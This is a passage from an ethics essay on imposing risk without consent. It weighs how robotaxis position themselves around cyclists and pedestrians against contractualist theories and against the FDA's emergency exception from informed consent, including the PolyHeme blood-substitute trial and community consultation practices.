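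Whether a cyclist benefits from the system depends on how much it includes. If the system is one company's robotaxis and she never uses them, she gets nothing in return. If it is all road transport, she gets ambulances, deliveries and a plumber who can reach her house, and almost anyone can be said to gain. A company will prefer the wider description. A fair test would be whether people gain from the particular change proposed, such as the 20-centimetre shift, because the cyclist would still have her ambulances if the car stayed in the middle.

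The legal philosopher Charles Fried also treats ordinary risks as a trade, but he justifies it on the grounds that people would willingly let others impose normal risks of death on them in return for the right to impose the same risks themselves. Nozick replies that children who die in accidents never receive their side of the bargain. It doesn't help them that every adult once faced the same danger, or that surviving children will grow up to impose it on others.

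Fried's argument is a form of hypothetical consent, which means agreement that people would give under stated conditions. Unlike presumed consent, it usually concerns an idealised person rather than a particular one, and its result depends on what that person knows. Someone with an equal chance of being the passenger, the cyclist or the lorry driver would agree to the car staying in the centre, because her average risk is 47.7 there, compared with 64.3 nearer the cyclist and 54.8 nearer the lorry. If she knew she was the passenger, she would prefer the car nearer the cyclist, whereas if she knew she was the cyclist, she would want it nearer the lorry.

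A designer can therefore get the imaginary person to agree to any of the three positions by choosing what to tell her. There are good reasons to hide her identity from her, since this stops her from favouring herself, but then fairness, not consent, justifies the position. The real cyclist has not agreed to anything, so the imaginary agreement does not bind her.

### Justifying a risk to each person

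Scanlon's contractualism asks what a person could reasonably object to, rather than what people agree to. An action is wrong if it breaks every set of general rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains how this works when the results are certain. Suppose that killing Bob would spare ten million people slight discomfort. Each objection must be based on what a rule does to a single person, so the ten million cannot add their discomforts together. Killing Bob is wrong because his objection to dying is stronger than any one person's objection to slight discomfort.

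Contractualists disagree about how to weigh objections to risk. *Ex ante* contractualists judge by people's prospects beforehand, so they discount each person's objection by how unlikely she is to be harmed. *Ex post* contractualists judge by outcomes, so if it is foreseeable that someone will be harmed, they give that person's objection its full weight, even if nobody can yet tell who she will be.

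An invented case shows how much these differ. An engineer is trapped in machinery under a junction and will die unless the city cuts the power. Cutting it also switches off the traffic signals, which gives each of a million road users an extra one-in-a-million risk of death. Either way, the expected number of deaths is one. In a more dangerous version, each road user's extra risk is 1 in 10,000, so the expected number of deaths from cutting the power is 100.

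| Way of judging | One in a million each | One in 10,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Total expected deaths | No difference | Leave the power on |
| Each person's prospects beforehand | Cut the power | Cut the power |
| Outcomes afterwards | Unsettled | Leave the power on |
| Agreement by people who do not know who they will be | No difference | Leave the power on |

If objections are judged by prospects, the engineer has by far the strongest one in both versions, because certain death outweighs any one road user's small risk. In the second version, acting on that objection saves one person but leads to 100 expected deaths. Rüger (2018) argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that judging by prospects has implications that contractualists would find very hard to accept, and prefers to judge by outcomes.

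The second version is easy to judge by outcomes. Somebody on the roads will almost certainly die, that death is as bad as the engineer's, and many contractualists let numbers break a tie between equally serious harms. The first version is harder because, if the road users' risks are independent, there is only a 63% chance that anyone dies. Endörfer calls a harm foreseeable when each of *n* people faces a risk of about one in *n*, as the road users do here, but also describes this as a probability near one that somebody will suffer the harm, which is well above 63%. When the probability is not close to one, contractualists disagree about how to discount the harm.

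The article *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third view, which discounts an objection to a risk if the harm depends on real chance, but not if people simply don't know whether it will happen. Suppose that a car's software cannot recognise one unusual cargo bicycle, and will hit its rider the first time they meet. The company knows only that its software has a flaw affecting one cyclist in a million, so it tells every cyclist that her risk is one in a million. The rider of the cargo bicycle has a much stronger objection than a one-in-a-million risk would give her, because her danger was never a matter of chance. The view is appealing for software because software faults tend to repeat, but it is less helpful to a designer who has to decide before anyone has found the fault.

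Judging by outcomes has its own serious problem, because it seems to forbid much of ordinary life. In a case that Endörfer takes from the philosopher Rahul Kumar, ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of being severely injured by parts falling off aircraft. Judged by outcomes, air travel would have to stop, because someone will almost certainly be hurt and that person's injury outweighs any one traveller's loss of a flight.

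Endörfer's solution is compensation. One of the ten million, an Amish farmer called Jeb, loses an arm. If $500,000 would fully make up for this, and Jeb gets it, he no longer has the strongest objection, and the aircraft can fly. Those who judge by prospects cannot explain why Jeb should get the money. Before the accident, a one-in-a-million chance of $500,000 is worth 50 cents, so a risk-neutral person would rather have a dollar in cash. The airline could pay Jeb a dollar in advance and tell him, after the accident, that it owes him nothing more. Endörfer finds this callous. A critic could reply that the duty to help injured people would cover Jeb anyway. Endörfer answers that a duty generous enough to replace the $500,000 would also make air travel acceptable when judged by outcomes, so judging by prospects would lose its main advantage.

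Death remains the hard case, as it was for Nozick. Endörfer accepts that a practice should stop if it will foreseeably kill someone and does not prevent comparable harm to anyone else, even if that means moving flight paths away from houses. Ambulances pass this test because, although exempting them from traffic rules may kill somebody at a junction, making them wait at red lights would kill more people.

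### A pedestrian who will never ride

Suppose a man walks to work along a robotaxi route and will never ride in one of the cars, which expose him to a one-in-a-million risk of death each year. He has not signed any agreement, and he has no other way to get to work.

If the cars replace human drivers who would have given him a risk of five in a million, he gains from them without riding in one. The cars then meet Hansson's condition for him, and a person in his position would have reason to agree. People who judge by outcomes can also allow the cars, since stopping them would kill more people like him. Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injury crashes is evidence that something like this is happening where its cars run.

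But if the cars carry people who would otherwise have taken the train, they add to the traffic and the pedestrian only loses. Hansson's exchange then fails unless the company gives him something else, and hypothetical consent works only if he is imagined not to know that he is the pedestrian. The cars are still acceptable when judged by prospects, because his one-in-a-million yearly risk of death is small beside a passenger's daily convenience. But in a city with ten million such pedestrians, about ten would die each year for other people's convenience, which makes the cars unacceptable when judged by outcomes. Compensating everyone would come to $9.40 each per year. He could easily accept that amount, but it would be tedious to deliver, and he would receive it without being asked whether he wanted it.

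On nearly every view, the pedestrian can object to a risk if robotaxis could provide a similar benefit at less risk to him. Even contractualists who judge by prospects accept this argument, which Endörfer credits to the philosopher Yunmeng Cai. So he may have to accept robotaxis and still be entitled to object to how they drive.

### Who chose the risk

The passenger and the pedestrian differ in what they chose as well as in what they gain. Goodall holds that planners should consider a road user's "vulnerability, voluntariness, and consent" when exposing her to risk, though he states this briefly and does not say how much weight each should get. In the lane example, all three favour the cyclist over the passenger. The lorry driver's case is less clear because he gave no consent and may have little choice about his work, but his cab protects him well.

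Kauppinen gives the fullest argument for counting choice. In one of his cases, three students jump over a wall in front of a truck, and the driver can either hit them or swerve onto the pavement and hit one pedestrian. Kauppinen thinks she must not swerve, even though staying on course endangers three people instead of one, because the students recklessly created the danger. In a second case, misleading signs have sent three marathon runners onto a road that is open to traffic. They could not have known it was open, so their claims equal the pedestrian's, and the driver may swerve to spare the larger number.

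A person is liable in this sense if she could have known that her action might create a dangerous situation, could have done something else without an unreasonable burden, and acted voluntarily. A liable person loses her right not to bear the harm, even if she does not deserve it and did nothing blameworthy.

Kauppinen applies this to Jerry, whose well-maintained self-driving car goes out of control and must either hit a sunbather in a park or plunge into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry chose to travel by car, which he knows is somewhat dangerous to others, while the sunbather made no such choice. So the programmer should direct most of the risk at Jerry. Because he was careful, his liability is low, and Kauppinen suggests that the car might choose at random, with perhaps a four-in-five chance of endangering Jerry and a one-in-five chance for the sunbather.

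The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that such a user did nothing different from every other user and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck may clear Jerry of blame without making it fair for someone else to bear the consequences of his choice. This seems right, but the argument is weaker for passengers with no reasonable alternative, such as disabled people with no other transport, because they would not be liable under Kauppinen's own conditions. When a robotaxi drives empty, the argument applies to no one, and the company can let the car take the damage.

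The theory would also be hard to implement in software, because a car would have to tell reckless students from lost runners in about a second. Kauppinen doubts that cars could do this soon, and suggests that human drivers might take over where there are many people around, even though more people might die in total. That is a lot of harm to accept for the sake of distributing it more justly, and some of it would fall on pedestrians.

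Berkey argues instead, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, that firms should program their cars to spread the risks of the road as equally as possible unless there is a morally compelling reason not to, such as reducing total harm. Berkey also suggests that people who choose to ride in vehicles should perhaps bear more than an equal share, because pedestrians put nobody at risk by using the road and cyclists put others at little risk.

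These two reasons can conflict. In the lane example, the centre has the lowest total risk, at 143. Moving towards the lorry raises the total to 164.5 but gives the passenger three quarters of the risk that she and the cyclist share. Kauppinen ranks liability above minimising harm, so his reasoning favours the lorry side if it extends from emergencies to ordinary driving. Berkey gives priority to reducing total harm, which favours the centre, but his remarks about cyclists suggest moving towards the lorry, and he does not work out how far those remarks apply. Neither view supports moving towards the cyclist.

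Berkey mainly criticises firms that favour their own customers. In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz manager, Christoph von Hugo, said that a car that can be sure of saving only one person should "save the one in the car". Borenstein and colleagues point out that a car has better data about the people inside it, so a rule that prioritises those it is more certain of saving will keep favouring them and give the maker little reason to learn more about anyone else.

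A firm might argue that even a car biased towards its passengers would make everyone safer than human drivers do. Berkey agrees that this would be better than keeping human drivers, if those were the only choices. But a firm could program the same car to share the improvement more evenly, and could tell customers that they would still be safer than before. Berkey is worried partly because he expected early automated cars to be luxuries, so that favouring their occupants would shift risk from rich to poor. Cheap taxi rides would weaken that part of the argument by letting poorer people ride in these cars too, but people who walk would still not share the passengers' advantage.

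Berkey concludes that no firm may be the first to sell cars that systematically favour their occupants, but that once one firm has, it is probably permissible for the others to follow. Otherwise customers would switch to the biased cars, and the other firms' restraint would protect nobody. This argument works only if nearly all customers would switch. If a firm keeps its cars in the centre of the lane and half its customers stay, those cars still put the cyclists they pass at less risk than biased cars would.

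### An order for deciding

A designer who has to act before philosophers agree can start with the people whose consent the system must have. The people it serves must each consent to their own risk, with a parent or guardian consenting for a child. The system also needs consent from any bystander it can easily ask before doing something to her in particular. For example, a robot should ask the visitor before it joins her in the lift. Nozick's view directly supports this, because he lets compensation replace consent only where asking is impossible or very burdensome. A contractualist who judges by people's prospects might let the robot enter without asking if the risk is tiny, although Scanlon's theory also allows people to object to how they are treated, apart from any harm.

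The next group is people whose objections the company must hear, although no individual among them can stop the cars. They face the risk repeatedly or get nothing in return for it, and they can be found: cyclists on a regular route, people who live beside a depot, fire crews. Goodall reproduces seven questions from Hansson that help to identify them, including how far the people exposed decide for themselves whether to take the risk, whether any of them cannot be informed or included in the decision, and whether the decision-maker benefits from other people's exposure. If the company does benefit, it should not be the only judge of the objections.

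Theorists disagree most about how much weight to give an objection here. Hansson holds that a cyclist whom a change makes worse off can insist on something in return. Theorists who judge by people's prospects would usually let a passenger's larger benefit outweigh the cyclist's small risk, provided the company has no safer way to deliver that benefit. Those who judge by outcomes would treat a foreseeable death among the cyclists as almost enough to rule out the change, unless it prevents other deaths.

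The company owes a justification to everyone else exposed to the risk. This includes a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind a robotaxi, because nobody could have identified her in advance. The justification should state the risk to people in her position, the safer options the company rejected, and why it rejected them. Goodall thinks the public might accept even a car that edges away from lorries if its makers were open about how it divides risk and could defend the result. Nozick and Endörfer would add compensation for anyone the cars injure. Neither openness nor compensation is adequate if the patient dies, so the justification to her has to rest on what the company did beforehand to keep the road clear.

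## The emergency research rule for acting without consent

Long before robotaxi companies did, medical researchers had to justify risks to people they could not ask. A person bleeding to death cannot discuss a consent form, yet doctors can learn which treatments work for such people only by trying them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, allows some trials without consent under a 1996 rule, 21 CFR 50.24, known as the exception from informed consent (EFIC). The review board that must approve research on people first has to find that the trial meets every condition in the rule.

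### Why the FDA wrote it

According to FDA's guide to the rule, *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011), ethical worries about studying patients who cannot consent had kept researchers from properly testing much of standard emergency medicine. When they did run controlled trials, they found that some standard treatments were useless or harmful. Emergency patients were already receiving unproven treatments without consent, and doctors were learning little from it.

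FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) announced the rule and responded to about 90 public comments. Most of the 16 opposing comments objected to any waiver of consent. Some objectors cited experiments in Nazi Germany and American radiation experiments on people who had not agreed to them. Some also complained that people who opposed such research had no way to opt out.

The FDA replied by citing the Belmont Report, a US statement of research ethics. The report holds that people who cannot decide for themselves are entitled to protection, and that how much they need depends on the risk and the likely benefit. The rule therefore requires other protections where consent is missing. For people who want to stay out of such research, the FDA suggested medical bracelets that record their refusal. It also pointed out that unconscious patients already get ordinary emergency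 treatment without consent. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a doctor giving ordinary treatment picks what seems best for the patient, whereas a trial usually assigns treatment by chance.

The Indian Health Service supported the rule but warned that some minority and poor communities distrust research and would refuse more often, so under a waiver researchers would enrol more of their members against their will. The FDA answered that it would not consider a rule that waived consent where people would refuse if asked, so EFIC has the same limit as presumed consent.

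### The six conditions

The patients must be in a life-threatening situation, meaning they will probably die unless someone interrupts the course of their condition. A trial may measure disability instead of death if the two are closely linked, as they are after a stroke.

Available treatments must be "unproven or unsatisfactory". A treatment is unproven if there is no substantial evidence that it works, even if every hospital uses it. It is unsatisfactory if it works but has drawbacks, such as saving few patients, acting too slowly or needing a refrigerator that ambulances lack. The FDA's list of drawbacks includes being only partially effective, which is true of many treatments.

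The trial must be necessary to find out whether the treatment is safe and effective. Researchers may compare it with a placebo, but both groups almost always get standard care as well. The researchers must also publish their results, good or bad, partly so that nobody repeats the experiment on more people who cannot consent.

Getting consent must be infeasible for three reasons at once. The patient's condition prevents her from consenting, the treatment has to start before a legally authorised representative (someone the law allows to consent for her) could do so, and researchers cannot reasonably tell in advance who will need it. The third reason might not hold for a drug that treats strokes during surgery, because researchers may be able to ask high-risk patients the day before.

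Taking part must offer the patient a prospect of direct benefit, so a benefit to future patients is not enough. Animal experiments and other earlier evidence must support that prospect, and the risks must be reasonable given her condition and the standard treatment.

Finally, the trial must be impracticable without the waiver. If some stroke patients are awake and results from them would also apply to comatose patients, researchers have to study the ones who can consent. But the results may not apply, because patients who are awake are often less ill.

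The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, issued a matching waiver for research that the FDA does not regulate. In a 1996 letter to research institutions, HHS said the waiver does not cover research involving pregnant women or prisoners.

### One patient

Suppose a cyclist is unconscious after a crash, and paramedics are testing a drug for head injuries. The researchers have estimated from earlier evidence that the drug can work only within an hour of the injury, a period the FDA calls the therapeutic window. The paramedics reach her after 15 minutes. They don't have to spend the remaining 45 looking for someone to ask, because the drug probably works less well the later she gets it. The review board has approved a ten-minute search.

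The paramedics first look for signs that the patient refuses to take part, such as a bracelet or a wallet card. If she wakes and says no, they must respect that, even if she is too confused to give valid consent. Next they try to reach a legal representative, whose refusal would also keep her out of the trial. If they can't find one, they try to ask a relative whether he objects. He needs no legal authority to object and can do it aloud. If two relatives disagree, they and the researchers must settle the matter before she can enter the trial.

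If nobody objects, or the paramedics reach nobody in time, they enrol her. The researchers must tell her about the trial as soon as feasible, or tell her representative or family if she remains incapacitated or dies. She can leave at any time without losing any care she is entitled to. The FDA does not require her consent to continue, although some institutions ask for more. The University of California, San Francisco, for example, asks for a signed form as soon as possible, according to its *Research in Emergency Settings*. Data already collected stay in the study even if she leaves. Otherwise, patients who did badly might withdraw their data more often, which would make the drug look better than it is.

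Canada's research ethics policy also allows emergency enrolment without prior consent, on six conditions. Unlike the US rule, it lets researchers test an alternative to satisfactory care, as long as the alternative offers a realistic possibility of direct benefit compared with that care. Some emergency trials use deferred consent, in which researchers treat the patient first and, as soon as they can, seek formal consent to continue.

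In *Alternative models of consent in out-of-hospital transfusion trials*, Peddle, Greene and colleagues (2026) argue against deferred consent for a Canadian trial of blood transfusion on the way to hospital. Many of the patients die or have no family available, so a study that depended on later consent could lose the people most in need of better treatment. The trial instead gives patients a bracelet with a web address, a letter on arrival and another about a month later, and lets them opt out of further data collection. This keeps the sickest patients in the study, but silence after a letter is poor evidence of agreement, whereas a conversation about deferred consent at least produces an answer.

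### Oversight of the whole trial

An independent data monitoring committee reviews the results as they accumulate and advises the company or institution running the trial on whether it is safe to continue. No single hospital could do this well, because each sees only a few of the patients.

The review board must keep minutes that summarise any controversy and how the board resolved it. The FDA says that a board that approves a trial over the objections of part of the community should record this and give its reasons. A board that rejects a trial must explain why in writing. The trial's sponsor must then promptly pass the explanation to the FDA and to other boards considering the same or a substantially equivalent study. Without this requirement, a sponsor could keep asking new boards until enough agreed.

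### The PolyHeme trial

The best-known dispute over the rule concerned PolyHeme, a blood substitute that Northfield Laboratories made from human haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. It was compatible with every blood type and could be stored for more than a year. Ambulances at the time usually carried only saline, which replaces lost fluid but does not carry oxygen, and badly injured people often bled to death before reaching hospital.

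The FDA authorised the company's final trial in March 2003. Paramedics gave injured patients either PolyHeme or saline, chosen at random. In hospital, the saline group received donated blood as needed, while the PolyHeme group stayed on PolyHeme instead of blood for up to 12 hours or six units. Staff sought consent to continue, but patients stayed in the trial by default if staff could not get an answer.

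Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson, who study research ethics, accepted the ambulance phase but not the hospital phase. In an open letter to review boards, which US senator Charles Grassley (2006) forwarded to the FDA, they argued that the exception ended as soon as suitable blood was available, because blood was an effective standard treatment, which the hospital had but the ambulance did not. They agreed that nobody knew whether PolyHeme or blood was better and that the two were worth comparing, but only in patients who consented.

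Kipnis and colleagues also asked why the trial simulated a 12-hour wait for blood when patients typically reached these hospitals within an hour. The likely reason was military use, since wounded soldiers sometimes wait that long for evacuation. If so, injured civilians bore any extra risk for the benefit of soldiers. UCSF notes that the Defense Department itself does not permit emergency research without consent unless its Secretary grants a waiver.

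Northfield Laboratories (2006) replied that the hospital phase could also save lives. Evidence was growing that early transfusions harm the immune system and contribute to organ failure, and published data suggested that PolyHeme might not have these effects. The monitoring committee had reviewed the trial four times, covering the first 500 patients, and recommended completing it. Staff tried to reach a representative or relative every half hour for two hours, then hourly until 12 hours after the injury, and less often for the rest of a month.

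The critics did not think the evidence showed that blood caused organ failure, because the worst-injured patients also need the most blood. Their main argument was that even if it did, a treatment with real faults can be satisfactory enough that doctors should not withhold it without permission.

Stonecipher (2007), in *Waiver of Consent in Medical Procedure Research*, traces the disagreement to 1998 FDA guidance, which counted an existing treatment as unproven or unsatisfactory whenever experts did not know whether the new one was better (clinical equipoise). On that reading, the hospital phase could qualify even though blood works in about 75% of cases. But any ethical trial comparing two treatments starts from equipoise, so the condition would exclude almost no such trials. Stonecipher concludes that the trial may have met the guidance, but not a reasonable reading of the rule.

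Officials also disagreed about the trial. A letter from the Senate Finance Committee (2006) reports that the Office for Human Research Protections, which is separate from the FDA, considered the trial unethical and had been raising concerns with the FDA since June 2004. The office also thought the public information played down the hospital phase and the risks. An earlier trial had shown one possible risk: ten patients given PolyHeme had heart attacks, and two of them died. According to BioCentury's *Northfield off on WSJ report* (2006), the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Northfield had not made those results public. Northfield said it had given the FDA the full data.

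The trial enrolled 714 patients. Lepley, writing for Virginia Commonwealth University, one of the sites, reports that 46 of the 349 patients who received PolyHeme died (13.2%), compared with 36 of the 365 controls (9.9%). If the treatments were equally safe, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about one fewer death per 100 patients with PolyHeme to eight more. At the university's own hospital, two patients died on PolyHeme and five died in the control group, which shows why a committee has to look at all the sites together.

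The hospital phase was also a poor test of the question it was apparently designed to answer. Xiao and Xia (2026), in *Hemoglobin-based oxygen carrier*, note that the typical patient reached hospital in 26 minutes and that only half of the controls needed blood. Results from such patients could reveal little about soldiers stranded for 12 hours. The FDA refused to approve PolyHeme in May 2009, and Northfield filed for bankruptcy, according to the review *Hemoglobin-Based Oxygen Carriers*.

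A later, more successful trial under the same rule gave patients plasma, the liquid part of blood, in air ambulances and left their hospital care unchanged. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* reports that the death rate was 9.8 percentage points lower than with standard care. Research without consent can therefore save lives, but this result does not justify PolyHeme's hospital phase, because the plasma trial did not withhold any hospital treatment that patients would otherwise have received.

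In 2006, after the controversy, the FDA issued new draft guidance and planned a public hearing, Agres reported in *FDA Reviewing Informed Consent Rules*. *Getting the ethics right regarding research in the emergency setting* urged regulators to revisit the "unproven or unsatisfactory" condition. Under the FDA's 2011 guidance, an effective treatment still counts as unsatisfactory if it has safety problems or only partly works, so a company could probably make Northfield's argument again.

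### The conditions applied to a pedestrian

Suppose a child runs in front of a robotaxi that cannot stop in time. Swerving towards the pavement would make the child safer but endanger a man standing there. The table compares this man with a patient in the ambulance phase of the PolyHeme trial.

| Condition | Bleeding patient | Man on the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening situation | In danger before the paramedics arrive | Safe until the car turns towards him |
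| Existing options unsatisfactory | Saline does not carry oxygen | Unclear, since the car might have slowed down earlier |
| Evidence needed | The trial tests a treatment and then ends | A taxi service carries passengers indefinitely |
| Consent infeasible | Too badly injured to decide | Able to decide, but there is no time to ask |
| Direct benefit | May survive because of the treatment | Gains nothing from the swerve |
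| Impracticable without the waiver | Patients who can consent are less badly hurt | Volunteers could take part in some tests on a closed track |

The car is under even more time pressure than a paramedic, who may have ten minutes to telephone a relative, while the car may have a second. But its designers decided how it would respond months earlier, when they were under no such pressure. Although they could not have known which man would be standing there, they could have asked people who use the street what they thought of a car that swerves towards the pavement. The emergency does not excuse the company's failure to consult those people, even though there was no time to ask the man himself.

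The rule also assumes that the same person is in danger, bears the risk of the treatment and may benefit from it. Here the child is in danger and benefits, while the man bears the risk. Someone might still justify the swerve because it prevents more harm than it causes, but that argument is separate from EFIC. The rule fits better if a cyclist lies unconscious in the road and an automated car stops across the lane to shield her from traffic. She is already in danger, cannot consent and may benefit.

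The PolyHeme dispute also suggests that an emergency justifies acting without consent only while the emergency lasts. The robotaxi described earlier that hit a pedestrian thrown into its path had almost no time to act before the impact. Afterwards it could have stayed still while someone checked where she was, but it pulled over with her underneath. Pulling over needed its own justification, as the hospital phase of the PolyHeme trial did.

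Commercial deployment is not research either. A trial is designed to answer a question and then end, and the need for the answer is part of what justifies going ahead without consent. A taxi company learns from its trips but would run them even if it had nothing left to learn. Early road tests come closer to research, but a company would still have to show that it could not learn the same things from simulation, closed tracks and volunteers.

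### Whether safer cars benefit bystanders

Defenders of automated cars can reply that human drivers already endanger a man on the pavement. If automated cars replace those drivers and hit fewer people, he benefits directly, as a patient does from a better treatment. Waymo's record with pedestrians is much stronger evidence of benefit than Northfield had for PolyHeme.

This is a good reply where the cars replace human driving and make each exposed group safer, but it does not justify everything the cars do, such as moving closer to a cyclist. Under the FDA's rule, the particular intervention being tested must have the potential to help the patient, so a hospital could not justify the risks of a drug by pointing out that its ambulances save lives.

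Direct benefit is also only one of the six conditions. Plasma probably saved patients' lives, but the researchers would still have needed consent from anyone able to give it in time. Similarly, a lower risk for pedestrians does not show that it was impossible to ask them beforehand.

### People at risk from a study they are not in

The FDA defines a research subject as someone who receives the treatment being tested or serves as a control, and its general rules require review boards to compare the risks to subjects with the benefits. Some studies also endanger research bystanders, people who are not subjects. Suppose an ambulance service tests faster driving on half of its next 10,000 emergency runs, and expects this to save five patients and kill one pedestrian. A board that considers only the patients will leave out the pedestrian's death.

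Researchers arguably owe the pedestrian less than they owe the patients. They use the patients to gain knowledge, which critics of the radiation experiments condemned, but endanger the pedestrian only as a side effect, as ordinary traffic does. However, the patients may benefit from the study, and the researchers must tell them about it and let them leave. None of this is true of the pedestrian, so the board has more reason to look out for her. This second argument seems stronger when the risk is death, because it makes little difference to her whether anyone was collecting data about her.

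At the least, researchers should include bystanders when they calculate the risks, and choose a safer design if it would answer the same question. They should also ask for consent from the bystanders they can easily identify. If a volunteer in an infection study might infect his flatmate, his consent does not cover her. If a study injures bystanders, researchers should tell them what happened, and the bystanders have a strong claim to treatment and compensation.

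EFIC already requires researchers to consult people outside a trial, both in the community where the trial takes place and in the one the patients come from. In the ambulance study, the patients might live in the suburbs while the pedestrians at risk work in the city centre, and researchers would have to consult both communities.

A cyclist can be both a bystander and a source of data in a robotaxi test. If a company randomly varies its cars' lane position and records how much cyclists wobble, it is experimenting on them in the ordinary sense. But a car is not a medical product, and a privately funded road test would usually fall outside both the FDA's rule and the matching HHS waiver. The cyclists could therefore be in an experiment that no review board has to approve.

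### Keeping the safeguards without the permission

A robotaxi company cannot rely on EFIC to act without consent, but it could adopt many of the rule's safeguards. The case for doing so is that the safeguards protect patients who face a risk nobody asked them about, and pedestrians are in the same position.

Some safeguards need little change. A company could give an independent committee its crash data, separated by type of road user, and publish the committee's advice. It could record why it started a service over residents' objections. If one city refused a service on safety grounds, the company could send the city's reasons to every other city considering it, as the sponsor of a rejected trial must send the reasons for rejection to other boards.

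Others have to be adapted. To notify everyone its cars pass, a company would have to identify them all, which would seriously invade their privacy. It could instead notify the people its cars hit and those it knows they nearly hit, and publish the risks for everyone else. A pedestrian cannot withdraw from a swerve that has already happened, but she could ask the company to delete video of her once any investigation is over. The HHS waiver excludes pregnant women, which a car cannot do, but its designers can account for the harm a collision would do to them.

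A monitoring committee would also have few crashes to judge from. At the human rate implied by Waymo's comparison, 5 million miles of driving would produce about 1.2 injury crashes with cyclists. If the cars drove that far in one city and had no such crashes, or three, the committee could conclude very little. It would have to look at near misses and combine results from many cities, even though a fault might depend on one city's streets.

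The main objection is that safeguards can make a weak justification look acceptable. The PolyHeme trial had a monitoring committee, public consultation, repeated calls to families and approval from 32 review boards, but none of these gave the doctors a good reason to withhold blood without consent. A robotaxi company could likewise publicly report every crash and still have no good reason for its cars to drive closer to cyclists than they need to.

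## Consulting the community before a system is deployed

Before an EFIC trial can start, its researchers have to consult the community and disclose their plans to the public. In community consultation, they explain the study to people it may affect, for example at a meeting where residents can question the doctors. They then report what those people think to the review board before it decides. In public disclosure, they publish the plans and risks beforehand, for example on a poster at a bus stop, and the results afterwards.

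The FDA wants consultation to show respect for people by telling them about a study in advance, and to reveal what researchers might miss about its effects on a group. Consultation also gives the review board the views of people who resemble the eventual patients. Disclosure is meant to inform the wider public about the study, so a legal notice or a letter to medical specialists is not enough. Disclosure should also include the concerns raised during consultation and any changes researchers made in response.

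### Why consultation is not consent

The FDA rejects community consent, in which a community's leaders agree to a study and researchers no longer need to ask each patient. Similarly, neither a mayor nor a passenger can consent to risk on a cyclist's behalf.

Some writers nevertheless think communities should have to agree. Synapse's *community consent neither a ceiling nor a floor* (2025) argues that researchers need community consent to work with biological data that affects people beyond those who agreed to share it. For example, a woman who uploads her DNA also reveals something about her cousins. This argument is compatible with the FDA's refusal to let community consent replace individual consent, because Synapse wants community consent where individual consent leaves out people who are affected.

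When a passenger taps "accept", other people on the road have not consented to the risk, so a city could hold a vote before robotaxis launch. A vote would let residents decide, which consultation does not, but a cyclist on the losing side would still not have consented. Consultation can only provide evidence for presumed consent. If most people in the cyclist's position say they would agree, it is more reasonable to believe that she would too.

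### Which community, and how much consultation

Researchers must consult both the community around the hospital, including its emergency staff and paramedics, and the people most likely to end up in the study. For a study of serious injuries, the FDA suggests reaching teenage boys, who have more car accidents, through their parents and high schools. To find out who is at risk, researchers can tabulate the age, sex and ethnicity of the last 50 to 100 patients with the condition. Informing elected officials does not count as consulting either community.

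No set number of meetings or surveys is always enough. The FDA says that a study testing a new treatment against a placebo may need extensive consultation, while one comparing familiar treatments may need less. The board has to judge how much is enough, and it should not assume that nobody objects just because nobody came to a meeting. If a particular group objects, such as a religious sect, the board can exclude its members from the study, provided that staff can identify them. If the whole community objects strenuously, the board can refuse to allow the study there.

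### What one trial did and what it cost

The RSI trial compared two sedatives, ketamine and etomidate, that doctors give before putting a breathing tube into a critically ill patient. It enrolled 2,365 patients at six US hospitals. Both drugs were already in common use, so the researchers planned a fairly light consultation. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail.

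Each hospital had to complete at least four consultation activities and four disclosure activities, chosen from a menu. Staff surveyed 789 patients and relatives in waiting rooms. The researchers invited more than 200 local groups to nine town halls and nine small panels, but the town halls drew only 156 people. The panels had 82 members in all, many of whom had been critically ill or had cared for someone who was. Panels of this kind pay members to spend two hours on one part of a study's design.

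This took an average of 139 staff hours and $18,822 per hospital, compared with the $50,000 to $60,000 reported for earlier trials. The hours ranged from 63 to 261. Staff estimated them from memory, and the figures exclude the coordinating centre's work. Consultation cost about $81 per participant, while disclosure cost about 2.5 cents for each of the 1.2 million views of the trial's advertisements. A sponsor that wants to report a large number of contacts can therefore do so far more cheaply through disclosure, even though advertisements don't collect opinions.

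About 96% of those surveyed agreed that the trial was important, and 92% "agreed with or were indifferent to" running it without consent. The second figure could mean that 90% agreed and 2% were indifferent, or that 50% agreed and 42% were indifferent. Someone who is indifferent has not agreed, and may not have understood the question. *Protocol for a parallel-group, superiority randomized controlled trial* (Brooks, Tallon and colleagues, 2025) combines answers in the same way for a trial of a phone app that alerts volunteers to a nearby cardiac arrest, reporting that 95% of 187 online respondents felt anywhere from "very comfortable" to "neutral" about it.

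The researchers in the sedative trial used what they heard to revise documents for patients, reword their messages and retrain the staff who approached families. One panel, made up of Black and African American residents, told them to work actively at building trust because of past abuses in research. These changes were improvements, but they concerned how staff talked to people, and the researchers did not keep a count of the changes or the reasons for them.

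### Results with the answers kept apart

A larger US trial is testing a clotting treatment for people bleeding heavily after an injury. *Interactive Media-Based Approach for an Exception From Informed Consent Trial* (Stephens, Carroll-Ledbetter et al., 2024) reports on 17,206 surveys collected from the areas around 52 hospitals. Respondents were asked whether they would want to be enrolled if they were badly hurt and unable to consent, and the paper reports the "yes", "no" and "I do not know" answers separately.

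For the Canadian transfusion trial described earlier, Peddle and colleagues report a national survey on enrolling patients without prior consent, in which many people said it would depend on the injury, the risk and the possible benefit. Bentzer, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes Towards Clinical Research in Acute Illness*, asked a randomly recruited panel of Swedes whether they would take part in emergency research. *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent* (Eussen, van de Koolwijk and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of survivors and relatives from a Dutch trial that used heart-lung machines during resuscitation.

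| Survey | People | In favour | Conditional, neutral or unsure | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
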